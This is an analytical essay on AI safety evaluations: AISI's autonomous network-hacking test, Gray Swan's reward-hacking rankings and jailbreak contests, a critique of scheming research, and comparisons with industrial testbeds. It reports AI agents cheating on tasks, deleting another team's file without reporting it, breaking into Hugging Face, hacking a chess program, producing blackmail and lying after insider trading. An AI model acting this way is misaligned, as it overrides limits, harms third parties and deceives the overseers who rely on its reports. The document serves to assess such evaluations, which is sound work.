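Several features of Zero Energy made the attack easier than intended or easier than it would be in a real company. An error in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that the models in effect started with a foothold in the network. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for login secrets, because they didn't work well inside the simulation. Automated security software was running, but nobody was monitoring the network. A typical run lasted 15 hours or more, which would have given a security team time to notice something, but the test didn't measure whether a team would have done so.

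Other differences made the task harder than a real attack might be. The network had no staff to trick, no cloud services and no neglected old equipment. The models had no internet access and no human partner. AISI considers the result a lower bound.

OpenAI had already rated the models "Critical", and AISI said that its results supported the rating. The results fit most of the requirements of the second route to that level. The target was hardened, the goal was general, and AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. The results are weaker evidence for the requirement that the attack run from start to finish, because the router error let the models skip part of the start. AISI plans to test that part separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

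This gap matters less than it might seem because the rating is a precaution. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the "Critical" level. One flawed but demanding test is enough to keep that possibility open. If a model had failed the same test, that would have been a weak basis for treating it as harmless.

AISI's result also can't show that the public version is safe, because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests and limited a more permissive version to approved security users. The case for release therefore depends on how well those safeguards and access checks work, which Zero Energy did not measure.

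### Ranking models by how often they cheat

Gray Swan's new tracker covers 17 benchmarks. The one that attracted the most attention, Reward Hacking, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Each model's score is its average cheating rate across the 25 scenarios.

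InternetUA's news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, while Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%.

Each of the 25 scenarios makes up 4% of the score. Grok 4.7 must have cheated in at least 13 of them to reach 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 to reach its score, so one odd task can't explain either result. But a score of 4.1% could come almost entirely from a single scenario in which the model always cheats, and a score of 8.0% from two. The order of models with scores this low might change if Gray Swan replaced one or two scenarios.

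The number of scenarios also limits what a perfect score could show. If a model cheated in none of the 25 scenarios, and they were a random sample of ordinary tasks, it might still cheat in up to 11% of such tasks (the 95% upper limit). Repeating the same scenarios would not lower that figure.

"Cheating" here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In Faisal's example, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. A company would want to know about that, but the agent may have been careless rather than trying to fool anyone. A customer can't learn from a single rate which of these problems a model has.

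Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that they stay out of training data. This makes it harder to tune agents to the test, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether each scenario is fair and whether the graders judged it correctly. Some of the laboratories Gray Swan may rank are also its customers. There is no sign that this influenced the scores, and the company publishes an independence policy. Laboratories that use its tests during development may also learn what its scenarios tend to look like.

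The tracker is less vulnerable where it draws on public contests. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to make models misbehave, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded, so even a result based on millions of attempts depends on whether skilled people took part.

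### Scheming models and talking apes

Counting behaviour in a fixed set of scenarios improves on the methods of some research on dangerous AI. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI, 2025) criticises studies of "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It compares these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

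The ape researchers reported remarkable successes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and analysed the results statistically. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and repeated requests for an orange. Funding collapsed after Terrace published these findings.

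Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in exaggerated terms. They also note that a small, overlapping group of researchers produced most of the papers. One study reported that models hacked a chess program. OpenAI's o3 did try to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and these might just have been bad moves.

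Summerfield and colleagues are particularly critical of elaborate fictional scenarios. In the blackmail tests, the designers had closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. The results show that a model can produce blackmail, but not how often it would do so in a less contrived situation. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict of instructions with a harmless story. If a model wavers in the same way between recommending two desserts, the original result was frightening because of its plot.

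They make a related objection to studies of evaluation awareness. A model that can sort transcripts into tests and real conversations may not recognise when it is being tested itself, just as an image classifier that can tell indoor from outdoor photographs can't detect where its own computer is. The objection also applies to Li and colleagues' later experiment, but much less to the Anthropic experiments that suppressed internal signs of awareness and measured a change in behaviour, because those compared the same model with and without the suppression.

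How far the critique applies depends partly on what a study claims. Researchers who saw a model trade on inside information and then lie about it called their result an existence proof and did not claim to know how common such behaviour was. One carefully documented case is enough to show that the behaviour is possible, provided the model wasn't simply told to lie. Summerfield and colleagues accept that scheming is possible in principle and say that some studies already use good methods. Their objection is strongest when others cite a case like this as evidence of what models tend to do.

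A later incident also weakens the complaint that test scenarios are contrived. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, and nobody had scripted the break-in. This shows that seriously unwanted behaviour can occur without a story that leads towards it. It does not prove scheming, since the agents were apparently still trying to complete the evaluation they had been given.

Gray Swan's ranking addresses the complaint about anecdotes because it reports rates, but it only partly addresses the complaint about controls. One could investigate why the agent deleted the other team's file by rerunning the task with a clearer notice that the file was in use. If the deletions stopped, the agent had probably overlooked the other team, but if they continued, it was willing to do the damage. A developer would need a different remedy in each case.

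### Where the comparison with industrial plants fails

Agent tests are easier to repair and replace than industrial ones. Researchers still use a recording of SWaT from 2015 and disagree about how to correct its labels. The American institute could fix AgentDojo's tasks and share the changes with everyone, and OpenAI had a new test ready within about two months of the Hugging Face incident. But hard tests still take a lot of work to build. According to Thesis9, AISI spent five months building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to remain challenging for some time, but models solved it the first time it was used.

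Institutes can also keep some of their test material private, as the American and British institutes did with the stronger attacks they wrote for AgentDojo. Developers can't look these up, whereas SWaT's attacks are public. But outsiders can't check private material for faults, which is also a problem with the private data behind most detector papers. Keeping the attacks private and the tasks public, as with AgentDojo, is a reasonable compromise because outsiders can still audit the tasks and the scoring.

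The tests differ most in what they have to prove. A plant operator needs to estimate how much a detector will miss, which takes a large and representative set of attacks. To show that a model is dangerous, one success is enough, as long as it is genuine and the conditions are realistic enough to matter. A narrow testbed can therefore provide good evidence of danger even though it is a bad basis for estimating a rate.

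A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little time, poor tools or the wrong instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but AISI noted that it might have with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.
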